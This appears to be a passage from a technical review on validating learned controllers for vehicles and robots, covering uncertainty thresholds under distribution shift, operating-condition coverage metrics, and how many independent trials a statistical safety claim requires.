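Plain pseudo-labels helped on the digits but did worse than the old threshold on both sets of photographs. On CIFAR-100 with mild noise, they lowered coverage from the old threshold's 75% to 42%. Source-tuning did much better, but it overshot the target coverage in the milder conditions and still fell far short of it on the noisiest digits. For the mildly noisy CIFAR-100 images, its sets contained more than twice as many labels as necessary.

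The unlabelled images would not have revealed these failures. Siahkali and colleagues prove that the target determines the average set size under plain pseudo-labelling, whatever the shift. In the experiments, the average stayed between 0.79 and 0.81 while coverage ranged from 26% to 78%. An engineer monitoring how often the network gave an answer would have seen about the expected 80% every time.

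None of these networks controlled anything, and the method doesn't apply directly to controllers that estimate quantities. If a pose estimator's score is the distance between its estimate and the true pose, using the estimate as the true pose makes every score zero. The engineer would need a second source of labels, with errors that differ from the estimator's.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Needed from the new conditions | Assumption in place of exchangeability | Guarantee | If the assumption fails |
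|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Unlabelled inputs or known frequencies | Same relation between input and outcome, overlap with old data, correct weights | Target coverage, averaged over the new mix of conditions | Coverage can fall to any level without warning |
| Robust threshold | A limit on the distance | The true distance is within the limit, which is below the error target | Target coverage for any shift within the limit | Coverage falls by at most the excess distance |
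| Adaptive threshold | The outcome of every step | Feedback is correct and prompt | Target error rate over a long run, for any sequence | The threshold settles at the wrong level |
| Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs | The model is mostly right, and classes are as common as before | Target coverage minus a bound on the model's error | Coverage can fall as low as for a wrong model, with normal-looking output |

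All four methods fail for the docking spacecraft, so its engineers still need labelled images that resemble the real ones, such as translated synthetic images. A car that predicts the movements of nearby traffic can instead adapt its margin continuously, because its sensors record the true outcome within a second. This works as long as its engineers also set a minimum margin, so that the margin doesn't shrink too far on a quiet stretch of road.

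## Measuring which operating conditions the data cover

None of these methods helps with a condition that nobody recorded or thought about. To find such gaps early, engineers compare the conditions in their data with those in which the machine has to work.

### The operational design domain

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the car is meant to work, such as weather, geography, time of day, and road features that must be present or absent. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides this domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters restrict one another. If the taxonomy allows speeds up to 130 km/h and bends as tight as a hairpin, the ontology has to rule out taking a hairpin at 130 km/h.

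The conditions a machine will actually meet, which ISO 34503 calls the target operational domain, may differ from its design domain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) write that the target domain is often broader in practice, but they compare test data only with the overlap between the two. A test suite can represent that overlap perfectly without showing how a car designed for dry motorways reacts when it starts to snow.

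Condition coverage is how much of the range of operating conditions a dataset or test suite represents. It is unrelated to a threshold's coverage rate, which can be 95% even when all the data were recorded on sunny afternoons.

### Counting combinations

Suppose engineers describe each driving situation by ten factors, such as weather, light, road type and traffic, and divide each factor into four values. This gives $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. Simulating each combination once for one minute would take about two years, and adding an eleventh four-value factor would increase that to about eight years.

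There are far fewer pairs of values than full combinations. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 720 in total. A single test case includes 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover them all.

This shortcut comes from software testing. Cody and Freeman (2023) report in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* that interactions between two, three or four components cause most software faults. It is less clear that pairs are enough for learned controllers. The robot policies that Xiao and colleagues tested did far worse under three kinds of disturbance together than under one.

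The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset $D$ is the share of all valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in it:

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}.$$

Here $D^t$ is the set of combinations in the data and $U^t$ the set of all valid ones. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. Their set difference coverage is the share of combinations in the new data $N$ that are absent from the old data $O$:

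$$SDCC^t(N, O) = \frac{|N^t \setminus O^t|}{|N^t|}.$$

Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. A value of 0 means the old data contain every combination in the new data, and a value of 1 means they contain none of them.

Suppose the old data contain three cases: a clear day in the city, a rainy day in the city, and a clear night on a highway. The new case is a rainy night in the city.

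| Values per combination | Combinations in the new case | Absent from the old data | Set difference coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain; night; city | none | 0 |
| 2 | rain-night; rain-city; night-city | rain-night; night-city | 2/3 |
| 3 | rain-night-city | rain-night-city | 1 |

The car has driven in daytime rain and on dry nights, but never through rain at night, when wet tarmac reflects headlights and street lamps. An engineer who checked each condition separately would miss this gap.

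With two values per factor, the old data contain all 6 single values, 8 of the 12 pairs and 3 of the 8 triples. Adding the rainy night in the city and a rainy day on a highway would supply the 4 missing pairs.

Other researchers measured coverage inside the network. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates, by analogy with the share of program statements that a test suite executes. Later versions counted combinations of active neurons. In 2019 Li and colleagues found no correlation between this kind of coverage and the number of natural inputs that a network got wrong. They also argued that most internal combinations arise only from inputs designed to cause errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) disputes the general conclusion,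 but its evidence comes from features of the data, so it doesn't support neuron coverage.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Combinatorial coverage gives a condition that a car meets once a year the same weight as one it meets every minute. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both have covered both animals. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is

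$$\tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% = 90.7\%,$$

and either tester could have found it by weighting the results in this way.

To do the same for a road or a railway, an engineer needs the probability of every combination of conditions. With Wiesbrock's probabilistic models, the engineer specifies only how common each single value is and how the factors depend on one another, for example that summer is warmer than winter, and an algorithm computes a joint distribution. The engineer can then draw test cases in realistic proportions or reweight existing results. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. The evidence that even rough frequencies work better than combinatorial selection comes from earlier experiments.

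Like marginal coverage, a weighted average can hide poor results for one group. Wiesbrock considers a detector that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. If it misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and both groups are equally common, the average is about $10^{-8}$. This roughly meets the requirement, even though the detector misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock proposes applying the requirement to each group separately, with all other conditions in their real proportions.

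Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measure how far a test suite is from the real proportions, using the total variation distance over categories of conditions:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |\pi_k - \theta_k|,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the suite and $\theta_k$ its share in real use. Because nobody knows $\theta_k$ exactly, they combine a prior guess $y_k$ with observations. If the guess counts for $n_0$ observations and category $k$ turns up $c_k$ times in $n$ real cases, the estimate is

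$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{n_0\,y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}.$$

If a guess of 10% counts as 10 observations, and there are 30 sightings in 190 real cases, the estimate is (1 + 30)/(10 + 190) = 31/200, or 15.5%. Varying $n_0$, the number of observations the guess counts as, gives a range of distances, which is wider when there are few real observations.

Their numerical example has five factors with two values each, which gives 32 categories, and uses 1,600 artificial scenarios. They oversampled difficult conditions, for instance by giving bad weather 1.4 times its normal weight. For $n_0$ between 5 and 20, they report distances between 0.001 and 0.005 and call the suite highly representative.

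That result is hard to reconcile with the oversampling. Calculated directly from the published probabilities, the distance between the suite and the assumed real proportions is about 0.11. The suite's own 1,600 counts were probably also used as the real-world observations. The estimate of real conditions would then be almost a copy of the suite, and the distance would grow nearly in proportion to $n_0$, as it does in the results. The formula is sound, but it needs observations independent of the suite.

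A test suite can miss a dangerous condition even when its distance is small and correctly measured. If black ice makes up 0.1% of driving, a suite without it can have a distance of only 0.001, even though black ice may account for many of the crashes. Combinatorial coverage would list black ice as missing. An engineer therefore needs combinatorial coverage to find rare gaps and frequencies to estimate the overall failure rate.

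### Learning the boundary from data

Instead of dividing conditions into categories, Christensen and colleagues estimate the boundary of the domain from recorded conditions. They treat each recorded condition $x_i$ as an anchor point with a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$ around it, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The total affinity of a condition $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big).$$

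If two anchors give a condition values of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give values near 0, its affinity is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The conformal rule sets this threshold so that the domain excludes at most a chosen share of conditions from the same source.

They tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain is known. One part gives vertical advice and has 622,110 anchor points, and the other gives horizontal advice and has 385,925. At a 10% exclusion target, more than 99% of the test points inside the estimated boundary were also in the true domain. However, the boundary enclosed only 59% of the true domain's test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% target applies to conditions like the recorded ones, and the recordings did not cover large parts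 of the true domain.

A simpler way to draw a boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data and checked whether each method wrongly included it. The hull included 55% of the points there because it fills in gaps, while the affinity method included 4%. The affinity method's figure fell to 0.6% when they also supplied examples from that region marked as outside.

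The boundary encloses the conditions in which a machine has operated, whether or not they were safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that it includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings and excludes valid conditions that were never recorded. They did not test the method on data from changed conditions.

### Scenes as graphs

Traffic is hard to describe with a fixed list of factors because the number of road users keeps changing. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) therefore represents each moment as a graph. Every road user is a node, and an edge connects two road users if one follows the other, or if they drive in neighbouring or opposite lanes within a set distance. For example, a vehicle counts as following another if it is no more than 100 m behind.

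The paper defines 18 small patterns, such as a car cutting in, and uses a program to search for each one in the larger graphs. It compares 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator with 17,000 real ones from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded in six American cities. The table gives the share of scenes that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Two isolated vehicles, one following the other | 31.8% | 42.3% |
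| Three vehicles at an intersection, including opposite traffic | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Four vehicles at an intersection, one pulling out of its lane | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Engineers who set a threshold using these simulated scenes would have almost no data from the last situation, which occurs in one in twelve real scenes. The simulated data also had gaps within patterns that both datasets contain. For instance, when a car had one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, the neighbour rarely drove at 12–15 m/s in the simulation, although that speed was common in the real data.

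The 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so the list left out the situations of more than a third of road users. Mühlenstädt and Bause avoided the need for a list by training a network to turn each graph into a point, with similar scenes close together. An engineer can then look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby. None of these comparisons included a driving system, so we don't know whether the missing scenes are also the dangerous ones.

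### Do coverage gaps predict failure in a new setting?

Lanus and colleagues proposed set difference coverage partly to predict how a model trained on one dataset would perform on another. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. Katragadda and colleagues used coverage gaps to decide which data to label, on six datasets with three kinds of classifier. Their best method, which combined coverage with the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, while an established method that did not use coverage came first in seven.

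In a more detailed experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map produced by an autoencoder. They counted an image as covered if each of its six pairs of factor values appeared in the upright images.

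| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in rotated images absent from upright ones | Pairs in upright images absent from rotated ones | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

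Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the measure helps find difficult cases. It was much worse at predicting the overall loss of accuracy. The share of new pairs absent from the old data, which an engineer would naturally use, stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of old pairs absent from the new data, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

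Most of the errors also occurred on covered images, which accounted for about three quarters of all errors at 45°. Two of the four factors depend on knowing the correct digit, so nobody could compute this coverage for new, unlabelled images.

Cody and Freeman looked for the same link in six small datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They split test cases into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, then computed what share of the combinations in the training data were missing from each group. The two shares almost always differed, and the difference grew with the classifier's accuracy.

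The difference in size between the correctly and incorrectly classified groups could explain much of this. On the wine data, the most accurate classifier got about 31 of 36 test cases right and 5 wrong. Each case contains 78 pairs of values, so the 5 wrong cases can contain at most 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs. Even if the errors were random, those 5 cases would lack most of the pairs found in the training data.

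Cody and Freeman also tried learning new features that separate the classes better, to see whether coverage would become more informative. It became more informative in 10 of 18 comparisons, stayed the same in 5 and became less informative in 3. This count is favourable because they chose the best of three learning methods in each comparison and used the test cases and their labels to learn the features.

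The most relevant test for learned controllers used a network that plans a car's path. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained it on driving in Singapore and tested it in Boston. They described each scene by which of nine patterns it contained, such as approaching an intersection or following a vehicle, and counted how often the same set of patterns occurred in the Singapore data. If a set occurs $c$ times and $n$ occurrences count as enough, then

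$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\min(n, c)}{n}, \qquad \text{competence} = \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{complexity}).$$

The complexity score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises when there are more kinds of objects, more obstacles, or other road users closer by. With 500 occurrences, $n = 2{,}000$ and a complexity of 0.4, the competence is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$.

Higher competence was only weakly associated with smaller errors in Boston. The correlations with four measures of error were between −0.087 and −0.103, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The share of paths that ended more than 2 m off rose as competence went from very low to medium. Braat and colleagues suggest two reasons. A planner can succeed in an unfamiliar scene, for example by staying put behind a stationary vehicle. The nine patterns also omit many relevant details, such as which side of the road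 people drive on, which differs between the two cities.

*BhopalMLS* (2026) reports clearer evidence that the content of the training data affects transfer. It tests networks that interpret laser scans of streets in the Indian city of Bhopal, where two-wheelers dominate the traffic. Compared with the full model, a version trained on less data lost 3.3 points in Bhopal and 4.1 points on datasets from elsewhere. A version trained only on cars lost 14.9 points in Bhopal, more than any other version, but less on the other datasets, where cars dominate. Leaving two-wheelers out of the training data therefore mattered mainly where they were common. This supports comparing the old data with a specific new setting instead of with every possible condition.

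All of these experiments concern training data and the accuracy of a model. None tested whether a safety threshold fails more often under combinations of conditions that are missing from its calibration data.

### Factors, bins and single sightings

Coverage can reveal a gap only in a factor that someone has chosen to record. When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder's map, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because the other factors hardly change when a digit rotates. A network can learn factors, as the autoencoder did, but an engineer who finds that region 17 of such a map is empty does not know what to record. Named factors are easier to act on, and engineers can add to the list whenever the existing factors do not distinguish the conditions of a failure from those of successes.

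Measuring coverage also requires labelling each scene with its factors. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for 68 types of traffic conflict in 90,000 real driving scenes. A person needs 10–15 minutes per scene, so labelling them all by hand would take about 19,000 hours. They instead trained a small network to copy the labels of a large vision-language model, which cut the time to 7.3 seconds per scene. The network's average F1 was 0.80 against reference labels that came mostly from automated rules.

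Labelling errors can make data seem to cover conditions that they don't. If a type of conflict never occurs but the labeller wrongly reports it in 0.1% of scenes, 90,000 scenes will appear to contain about 90 examples. People should check the examples of any rare condition before counting it as covered.

The choice of bins raises a similar problem because it changes the measured coverage. Suppose a fleet has recorded speeds of only 30 and 70 km/h. With two bins, one for speeds up to 50 km/h and one for higher speeds, coverage is 100%. With ten bins of 10 km/h each, it is 20%. Cody and Freeman use an algorithm to group each feature's values into five bins. The algorithm sets the boundaries, but someone still has to choose the number of bins.

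A better criterion, proposed by Wiesbrock, is to split each category until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. If a detector works equally well in light and moderate rain but fails in heavy rain, heavy rain needs its own category. But this requires knowing where the detector fails, which is what engineers run the tests to find out. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly ever do this systematically and recommends making the categories as narrow as is practical.

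Christensen and colleagues use bell-shaped functions instead of bins, but they have to choose the width of those functions. In a sparse example with five parameters and a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.03 with one rule for the width and reached 0.59 with another.

The most serious objection is that seeing a condition once does not show that the controller handles it safely. Combinatorial coverage counts the pair of rain and night as covered after a single frame, even if the car crashed in the next one. Requiring a minimum number of cases, as Braat and colleagues do, solves part of the problem.

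Another experiment with the rotated digits shows why the number of test images with an absent pair can matter, as well as the share of pairs that are absent. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15° and another on digits at 0°, 15° and 30°, then tested both at 30°, 45° and 60°. The share of pairs in the test data that were absent from the training data was almost the same, at 7.8% and 7.0%. But the number of test images with an absent pair fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, and accuracy rose from 73% to 85%. Better coverage could explain the higher accuracy, but the second network also had a third more training images and was trained on digits at 30°, one of the test angles.

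Covering more operating conditions does not show that the controller behaves safely in them, so coverage is most useful for deciding where to test next. For each combination of conditions, engineers can record the safety threshold's false alarms and misses, as well as whether the combination appears in the data.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the properties it lists for data used to train, test and validate AI components include accuracy, completeness, independence of datasets, traceability and representativeness. Data are representative if they are free of biases and their distribution corresponds to the environment they are meant to capture.

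Representativeness and completeness can conflict. Black ice is rare, so a test suite with enough of it for a useful test is no longer representative. A developer can satisfy both aims by oversampling rare conditions and then weighting each condition's results by its real frequency.

According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the specification requires well-defined coverage of the operational domain but leaves the bin boundaries to standards for each field or, where there are none, to expert judgement. Two developers could therefore both report full coverage of speeds up to 100 km/h, one with two equal bins and the other with ten, and only the second would have needed data from above 90 km/h.

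## How many trials a safety claim needs

The second premise of the argument from data to road was that there are enough cases. A test suite can include every condition on an engineer's list and still have too few runs to estimate the failure rate well. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how rare failure has to be, and many datasets contain far fewer independent trials than data points.

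### A clean record

Suppose a controller fails in a share $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ runs in a row go well is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 13.9%, the chance of 20 clean runs is 5%, and a controller that fails more often is even less likely to manage it. An engineer who has seen 20 clean runs can therefore rule out failure rates above 13.9% with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is

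$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

where the approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is 9.5% for 30 runs, as in the racing-car filter's cells without a violation, and 5.8% for 50. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 clean runs.

For a car in continuous use, engineers can count hours instead of runs. If failures occur at a constant rate, $T$ hours without one support a claim of at most $3/T$ failures per hour. A claim of one failure in a billion hours, a target familiar from aviation, needs three billion hours without a failure. That would take one car about 340,000 years of driving day and night, or a thousand cars about 340 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the controller restarts the count, unless the engineer can show that the old record still applies.

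### Trials with failures

When some runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The engineer looks for the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of only 5%. With $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the bound $p$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

For one failure in 50 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate $p$ is the solution of $(1-p)^{50} + 50\,p\,(1-p)^{49} = 0.05$, which is 9.1%. The observed rate is 2%, and without the failure the bound would have been 5.8%.

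The full Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower end, and it usually allows a 2.5% error on each side. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials. That allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%, compared with 13.9% from the one-sided bound. They also warn against using the textbook margin of error, which is based on a normal curve, when success rates are near 0 or 1. If all 20 trials succeed, that margin is zero, even though 20 trials can't rule out failures.

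*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for testing controllers bought from outside suppliers and calculates how many runs it takes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

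Approving a controller that is only slightly better than required takes very many trials. A much better one needs few, so improving the controller can take less work than continuing to test it.

### Frames, drives and cities

All these formulas assume independent trials. Engineers can come close to independence in a simulator by restarting each run with new random conditions, as GS and colleagues did, but this is much harder on the road.

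Suppose 10,000 video frames contain no errors. Treating each frame as a trial gives a bound of 0.03%. But the frames come from ten drives of 1,000 frames each, and errors in any two frames of the same drive have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of an average of $m$ equally correlated values is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one value and $\rho$ the correlation. The bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. Here it is $1 + 999 \times 0.3 = 300.7$, so the 10,000 frames carry about as much information on the error rate as $10{,}000/300.7$, or 33, independent frames. Putting 33 into the zero-failure formula gives a bound of roughly 8.7%.

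Longer recordings barely help, because a drive counts as at most $1/\rho$, or 3.3, independent frames, however many frames it contains. Ten more drives would double the total number of independent frames.

Even the figure of 33 depends on how strongly errors are correlated, which the engineer can't measure from a record with no errors. If any fault would spoil an entire drive, the correlation is 1 and the engineer has ten trials, with a bound of 26%. Gao and colleagues recommend the cautious count, which treats an episode of 1,000 steps as one trial.

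Drives can be correlated too. Suppose a team makes 200 drives in each of five cities, and outcomes within a city have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 drives then provide about as much information as 48 independent drives. If the claim is about cities in general, the sample size is five. By the zero-failure formula, no failures in five randomly chosen cities is compatible with failures in up to 45% of all cities. To claim that the car works in 95% of cities, the team would need to see no failures in 59 randomly chosen ones.

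An engineer should therefore count the independent conditions in a dataset as well as the cases. If all the rain in a dataset fell in one storm, a measure of condition coverage would count rain as covered, even though the dataset contains only one rainstorm. Another thousand frames of that storm would add very little evidence about other storms.

### Choosing a winner after the test

Suppose a team builds 20 monitors with different scores and smoothing windows, and each one misses 10% of dangerous situations. The team tests them all on 30 recorded dangers. Each monitor has a 4.2% chance of catching all 30. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one monitor catches all 30 is 58%. That chance is lower if the monitors tend to miss the same situations. The team would then report with "95% confidence" that the winner misses at most 9.5% of dangerous situations, when it actually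 misses 10%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the best monitor on one set of cases and test it on another. If data are scarce, the team can instead divide the allowed error among the monitors, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 20 monitors, each gets an error allowance of 0.25% instead of 5%. Showing a miss rate of at most 10% then takes 57 cases without a miss, compared with 29 for a single monitor.

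This works only if the team fixes the list of candidates in advance. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), on AI agents that decide when to stop a medical diagnosis, has the same requirement for its candidate stopping rules. GS and colleagues applied the correction to nine levels of sensor and command noise. With nine levels, a test with no failures would need 88 runs per level, instead of 45, to meet the 5% limit.

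Using the test cases to set a single threshold on a fixed score is less of a problem. If an engineer sets the alarm level just below the lowest score of 30 independent dangerous cases, the observed miss rate is zero by construction. But the chance that the true rate exceeds $t$ is $(1-t)^{30}$, so the 9.5% bound still holds. It fails if the engineer also used these cases to choose the score, or looked at the results before deciding how many misses to accept.

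### Stopping early

Real trials are expensive, so engineers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. Suppose an engineer follows their table this way, starting with 45 runs, continuing to 77 if one has failed, then to 105 and 132 if necessary. A controller that fails just over 5% of the time would have about a 20% chance of passing at one of these four points, although each row of the table, used alone, limits that chance to 10%. The chance is higher because each extra check gives the controller another opportunity to pass by luck. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, describes the same effect as a common form of p-hacking.

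Some tests remain valid however often the engineer looks. One kind works like a series of bets. The engineer starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is $m$. After run $n$, the capital becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda\,(m - Y_n)\big),$$

where $Y_n$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the failure rate really is $m$, the bet is fair. If it is higher, the engineer loses on average. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 then says that the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can check after every run and declare the failure rate below $m$ as soon as the capital gets there.

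With $m$ at 5% and the largest permitted bet, 59 clean runs are enough, as in the fixed test, but a single failure reduces the capital to zero. With half that bet, each clean run increases the capital by 2.6% and each failure halves it. The test then takes 116 clean runs, plus about 27 more for each failure.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses such bets to decide whether a new policy may replace an old one. The test reweights recordings of the old policy, so the new one doesn't have to drive. If the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions twice as often as the old one did, the penalties that followed count double. The policies must therefore be fairly similar, and the engineers must not have used the recordings to train or choose the new one.

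Tangri and Calliess cover an unlimited series of updates by dividing one error budget into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. In three simulated tasks, their method kept violations within the guaranteed limit and gained more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. But it guarantees only that the average cost is below a limit, and it assumes that the real system's dynamics stay fixed.

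A Bayesian test starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before testing. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, treated every success rate as equally plausible. They approved a simulated landing controller once there was a 95% probability that it succeeded at least 95% of the time, and rejected it once that probability fell to 5%. With this prior, the probability is 43% after 10 successes in 10 trials and more than 99.99% after 200 successes in 200 trials.

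The test rejected nine of the 12 controllers within 30–32 runs, approved one after 74 and left two undecided after 100. A sequential test can thus eliminate a bad controller quickly. The approval is puzzling, because the stated rule approves a controller after 58 runs without a failure or 92 with one, but never after 74. The rule also gives a controller more than one chance to pass, so one that fails 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of approval within 100 runs.

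Sequential tests save the most trials when they compare two policies. According to Gao and colleagues, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy in a fixed test. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trials by up to 70% compared with fixed tests. They also gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, which reduced the number by up to 50% compared with sequential tests that record only success or failure. Their test assumes independent trials, and it only ranks the policies, so one that is clearly better can still fail far too often.

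### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are easy to do in large numbers, but their results may be biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this bias by running some trials both in reality and in simulation. For example, if a policy averages 0.80 over many simulated runs, and the simulator's scores in the paired trials are 0.15 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

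Its precision depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies from pair to pair. If both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. A simulator that predicts individual results less well than this makes the estimate worse under these assumptions, however many runs it adds.

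The robot arm experiments fit this pattern. With 60 paired trials, the method saved more than 25% of real trials when the correlation was 0.72, more than 20% when it was 0.59, and none when it was about −0.05. At the 0.72 correlation, 700 extra simulated runs narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each trial in that case averaged runs from five starting positions for one object, so 300 real runs correctly counted as 60 trials.

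The guarantee assumes that all test environments are independent draws from the conditions of interest. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent those conditions, and took the extra simulated objects from a different collection. Their intervals are therefore less certain than the theorem implies.

The method also helps little with rare failures. If the simulator missed no real failures in 60 pairs, it could still miss failures in up to 4.9% of runs, by the zero-failure bound. Only more pairs can lower that figure, no matter how many simulated runs succeed.

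### Verifying from sampled starting states

A verified run can provide much more evidence than an ordinary one. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 starting states for controllers that steer by camera. For each state, they used a program to try to prove that the vehicle would stay in its lane for a set number of steps, whatever images an image generator produced. Each proof covers every combination of light and texture that the generator can produce.

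If the program verifies a share $v$ of $N$ starting states, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of all starting states that are safe is at least

$$v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the bound is the observed pass rate minus 3.0 percentage points. If every state passed, the bound would be 97.0%, whereas the zero-failure formula would give 99.85%.

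The proof requires exact knowledge of how the vehicle moves. It also requires that new drives start from the same distribution of states and that every real camera view lie within a fixed distance of some generated image. In the experiments, the generated images were greyscale and measured 8 by 16 pixels. For a small physical car, the team adapted the generator with 400 photographs. No set of photographs can establish that the generator comes close to every view the car will see, so this last condition has to be an assumption.

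### Two worlds with the same test results

Every method described so far bounds the failure rate only in the conditions the trials were drawn from. To bound it in other conditions, an engineer needs an assumption about how those conditions relate to the tested ones. This need is logical, so better statistics cannot remove it.

Imagine two worlds, A and B, that differ only on black ice, which the team has not tested. In world A the controller never crashes on black ice, and in world B it always does. Let $D$ be the test results and $U(D)$ the bound that some method derives from them for the crash rate on black ice.

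1. The worlds agree on all tested conditions, so any set of results is equally probable in both.
2. The method sees only the results, so it produces any given bound with the same probability in both.
3. In world B the crash rate on black ice is 100%. If the method is right at least 95% of the time there, it can give a bound below 100% at most 5% of the time.
4. By step 2, the same is true in world A:

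$$P_A\big(U(D) < 1\big) = P_B\big(U(D) < 1\big) \le 0.05.$$

So even in the world where the controller is perfect, a method that is reliable in both worlds must almost always return "up to 100%". The proof does not depend on the number of trials, so a billion hours on dry roads would not change the result.

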